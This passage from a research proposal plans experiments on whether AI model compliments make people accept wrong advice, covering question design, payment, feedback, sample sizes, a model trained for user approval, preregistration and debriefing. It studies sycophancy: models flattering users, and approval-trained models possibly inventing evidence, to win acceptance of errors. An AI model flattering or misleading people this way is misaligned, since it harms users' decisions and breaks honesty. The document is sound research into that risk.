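Researchers who also want to study agreement could run a separate experiment in which participants first say which way they lean, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. Their participants weren't paid for stating a leaning, but the answers were still informative. Among people who got no advice, those who leaned high later chose significantly higher numbers in 29 of the 30 tasks. In the new experiment, the assistant would support or contradict the stated leaning at random, with or without a compliment. If someone leans towards the fridge, the wrong reply endorses an existing error and the right reply corrects it, so the experiment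 could also test whether praise makes a correction easier to accept.

Combining the two experiments would save money, but stating a view can change how people respond to advice, as it may have done in Lee's trivia games. The project LaMontagne describes varies verbal and numerical sycophancy independently and records people's initial confidence, and both would be worth copying in the separate experiment.

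### Questions, payment and checking

One question about bread can't show much about advice in general, so the researchers should write roughly 48 questions on varied subjects. Each participant should get a random 12, with right advice on six and wrong advice on six. Each question needs a definite correct answer and a plausible wrong answer. It is best to offer only these two options, so that anyone who rejects the wrong answer chooses the right one.

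The researchers can test the questions on other people first. Jones and colleagues gave their 30 questions to 90 students, whose accuracy ranged from 19% on a puzzle about a canoe to 88% on one about a lottery. Wrong advice can do little harm on questions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong.

Participants should also have something to lose. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because their AI nearly always got these wrong. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. In the experiment where the advice appeared automatically, these incentives raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, still below the 27% that people got without AI.

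Paying participants for correct answers could shrink the effect of flattery, since people rely less on shortcuts when more is at stake. The study would then understate the effect on people who ask casual questions. But without payment, participants might accept the advice only because they don't care which answer they choose, and that seems the worse problem.

An "I don't know" button is useful for the same reason. Without one, participants who doubt the advice have to guess, and half of those guesses will look like acceptance. Few people will press the button when they can see AI advice. In the same experiment, 35% of unpaid answers without AI were "I don't know", compared with 1% when AI advice was on the screen. Researchers will miss any effect of compliments on that small number unless they report these answers separately from rejections.

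Participants should be free to look things up, as they are at home. Jones and colleagues forbade outside sources and excluded people who admitted using them. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record outside searches, so they couldn't tell how people who overrode the AI had reached their answers. Yazan and colleagues put a search button beside the chatbot, but participants in a pilot abandoned its plain search engine for Google. The study should offer the tools people already use and log their use. It should keep participants in the analysis whether or not they check the advice, because praise may affect whether people accept wrong advice by changing how much they check it.

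At the end of the study, participants rate the assistant's warmth and say whether it complimented them, because asking sooner would draw attention to the compliments. Their answers show whether they noticed the praise. It was doubtful that participants noticed the tone in Sun and Wang's experiment or the warmth in Oleksa's. The researchers should still include people who didn't notice the praise in the analysis, since flattery may work best on them.

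### Feedback on earlier answers

Jones and colleagues' experiments help settle whether participants should learn the right answers as they go along. In the third experiment, 420 students discussed questions with an AI or read its hints. The AI was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence.

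| Students who had conversations with the AI | Adopted its wrong answer after it had been right four times | Adopted its wrong answer after it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust the adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, students followed it about as often as the adviser that had always been right (the ten-point gap could easily be chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, students followed the two advisers 89% and 90% of the time on questions they were unsure about.

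The main study should therefore give participants no feedback until the end. People who ask an assistant about bread rarely find out that it was wrong, and participants who did find out would soon stop listening to any version of the assistant, which would hide the effect of praise. An assistant that is wrong half the time is much worse than those people normally use, but the results suggest that participants may not notice without feedback.

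When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were almost as likely to adopt a false claim from the AI as a true one. People who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to adopt a true claim than a false one. If participants know too little to tell right advice from wrong even without praise, praise can't make them worse at it, and the study would find no loss of discrimination for that reason alone. Some of the 48 questions should therefore cover things most people know something about, even if they aren't sure of the answer.

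The study should include a small separate test of feedback. After the 12 main questions, participants could answer four more, with a random half told the right answer after each. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, when students disagreed with an adviser that was always wrong, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. If this rate falls more slowly for an assistant that gives compliments, flattery helps a bad adviser keep its influence after people learn of its mistakes.

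### Several sessions

A single session would miss any effect that builds up or wears off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people were assigned to an AI or to no AI, and those with an AI had a conversation every other day. People felt better understood over time, and the increase was steeper with the agreeable version, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier chats. Their mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. The trial varied agreement rather than praise, which may have different effects, and users may stop reading the compliments by the second week.

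Three sessions over eight days, with four main questions in each, would be a reasonable compromise. On the last day, participants also answer the first day's questions again without the assistant. If people discount a compliment at first and later forget to do so, as Chan and Sengupta's shoppers seem to have done, some who rejected the assistant's wrong answer on the first day will choose it on the last.

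Some participants will drop out between sessions, and dropout rates may differ between groups if one version of the assistant is more pleasant. This doesn't affect the first session's results, so the researchers should report them separately.

### How many people

The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

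$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people who each answer one question with wrong advice. For 40% and 52%, this gives 267.

Asking each person six such questions reduces the number, though not to a sixth, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is likelier to accept the next. Yazan and colleagues' model of wrong answers gives an idea of how much likelier. It puts the variance between people at 2.02 and between questions at 0.40, and a logistic model assigns 3.29 to individual answers. The correlation between two answers from the same person is therefore about

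$$\rho = \frac{2.02}{2.02 + 0.40 + 3.29} \approx 0.35$$

If each person gives six answers with this correlation, the study needs $1 + 5\rho = 2.75$ times as many answers in total as it would if the answers were independent, so each group needs 267 × 2.75 / 6, or about 120 people. The correlation is uncertain, and the unadjusted figure may be higher because Yazan and colleagues adjusted for trust and other differences between people. At 0.5, each group would need about 156 people.

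It takes more people to show that praise affects wrong advice and not right advice. The researchers have to compare two effects, each with its own random error. Suppose praise raises acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 52% and leaves acceptance of right advice at 80%. The four variances now add up:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(0.24 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16)}{0.12^2} \approx 440$$

That is the number in each of four cells (right or wrong advice, with or without praise) if everyone answers one question.

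Even 440 is too low, because it is based on effects measured in percentage points. On that scale, a general readiness to accept advice can look like a reduced ability to tell right advice from wrong. A test on the log-odds scale avoids this mistake but needs about 690 people per cell. The table also gives the sample sizes needed when each person answers six questions with wrong advice and, in the last two rows, another six with right advice.

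| What the study should detect | People per group, one answer each | People per group, six answers of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice rises from 40% to 52% | 267 | 122 |
| It rises from 40% to 46% | 1,065 | 488 |
| It rises from 40% to 43% | 4,231 | 1,939 |
| A 12-point rise for wrong advice only, in percentage points | 441 | 202 |
| The same, in log-odds | 688 | 315 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that a person's tendency to accept right advice is unrelated to their tendency to accept wrong advice. The two are probably related, because Yazan and colleagues found about as much variation between people when they analysed all the answers together (2.00) as when they analysed right and wrong answers separately. If they are related, comparing each person's two rates cancels out much of that variation, and the study would need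 fewer people.

In the proposed study, combining the two positions gives three groups of 600 people, who see praise of the question, praise of ability or the friendly version. These groups are large enough to detect a six-point rise for either kind of praise over friendliness, after correcting for the two comparisons. They are also just large enough to show that praise changes acceptance of right advice by less than five points, if that is true. Showing this needs a separate test, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none.

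The study would still miss a three-point effect. A single compliment could easily have an effect that small, since Yazan and colleagues' whole warm style may have added as little as two points. More participants would help, but they wouldn't make up for having too few questions if praise works on some topics and not others. At the £12.50 an hour that Yazan and colleagues paid, 50 minutes each from 2,400 people would cost £25,000 before bonuses, so an AI company could afford to triple the study.

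### Testing a model trained on approval

The main study uses compliments that researchers wrote. A second study would test whether the praise a model learns to give when trained for approval makes users more likely to accept its wrong advice.

The researchers need two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training rewarded user approval. Both copies answer the same questions, and participants judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Wen and colleagues did this with their models and let each evaluator see a question only once. To keep the comparison fair, they counted wrongly approved answers only on questions that both versions had got wrong. The new step is to remove the praise from a random half of the replies. Suppose participants accept wrong answers at these rates:

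| | With praise | Praise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval training | 40% | 40% |
| After approval training | 52% | 42% |

Training raised acceptance of wrong answers by 12 points with the praise left in and by two points with it removed, so the praise accounts for ten of the 12 points. If the bottom right figure were 51%, praise would account for only one point, and the trained model must have become more convincing in some other way, such as by inventing evidence. Detecting the ten-point difference takes about 350 people per group if each person judges six wrong answers.

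Praise is hard to remove without changing anything else. A researcher can delete "What a smart question!", but "your clever plan to use the fridge" needs rewriting, and a language model asked to do that may also fix typos or change the tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing two rewrites, one without the feature being studied (here, praise) and one with it put back, so that the side effects cancel out. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used this method.

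The side effects of rewriting cancel out only if they are the same when praise is added as when it is removed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. When language models graded simple rewrites from 1 to 10, rewrites that added a feature scored about 9.4, and those that removed one scored 8.0 or 8.4, depending on the grader. People should therefore compare a sample of the replies with and without praise to check that the mistake, the reasons and the apparent confidence are the same in both. Where possible, the rewriter should restore praise in the model's own words, so that the study doesn't test the rewriter's compliments instead.

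### Preregistration

With seven versions of the assistant and several outcomes, the researchers could almost certainly find some comparison that looks significant, so they should publish their plan before collecting data. The plan should name the main outcome (acceptance of wrong advice), the two main comparisons (each kind of praise against the friendly version) and the test for discrimination. It should also set the rules for excluding people, preferably based only on data from before they saw any advice. Jones and colleagues included very easy questions in their opening survey, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and excluded people who got them wrong.

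Publishing a plan before the study lets readers tell predictions from ideas that came after seeing the results. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in three experiments. Payment improved accuracy in all three, though this finding came from exploratory analyses, and readers know to treat it as such.

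Plans can also contain mistakes. Jones and colleagues planned to compare the last question with the first to test whether a good record made advisers more persuasive. They later realised that advisers had argued for the truth more often on the first question, which made the comparison unfair. They reported both the planned comparison and a better one, and made clear which was which.

### Consent and debriefing

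Telling participants in advance that the compliments are random would spoil the study, but they can still agree to being misled. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and that they would get a full explanation afterwards. The researchers also warned in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct, yet 79% of students still accepted its answer on the last question of the first experiment. So warning participants that the adviser can be wrong need not ruin the study. The warning should be as brief as the notices on real chatbots, and the same in every group, since Lee's results suggest that people who expect errors may treat compliments as a trick.

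Afterwards, participants get a list of every question with its right answer, as in Jones and colleagues' study, and learn which advice was wrong. They also learn that the compliments had nothing to do with them, which may be a little disappointing for some. A list may not undo a belief that someone has held for a week, so the researchers can ask the questions again and explain any that people still get wrong.

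The researchers should pay all participants the full bonus, because it would be unfair to penalize them for believing false advice the researchers gave them. Once the researchers have explained that they gave false advice, participants should be able to withdraw their answers. The researchers should send this explanation to everyone who started the study, including people who quit after the first session. Otherwise, those people could keep following false advice, such as storing bread in the fridge.
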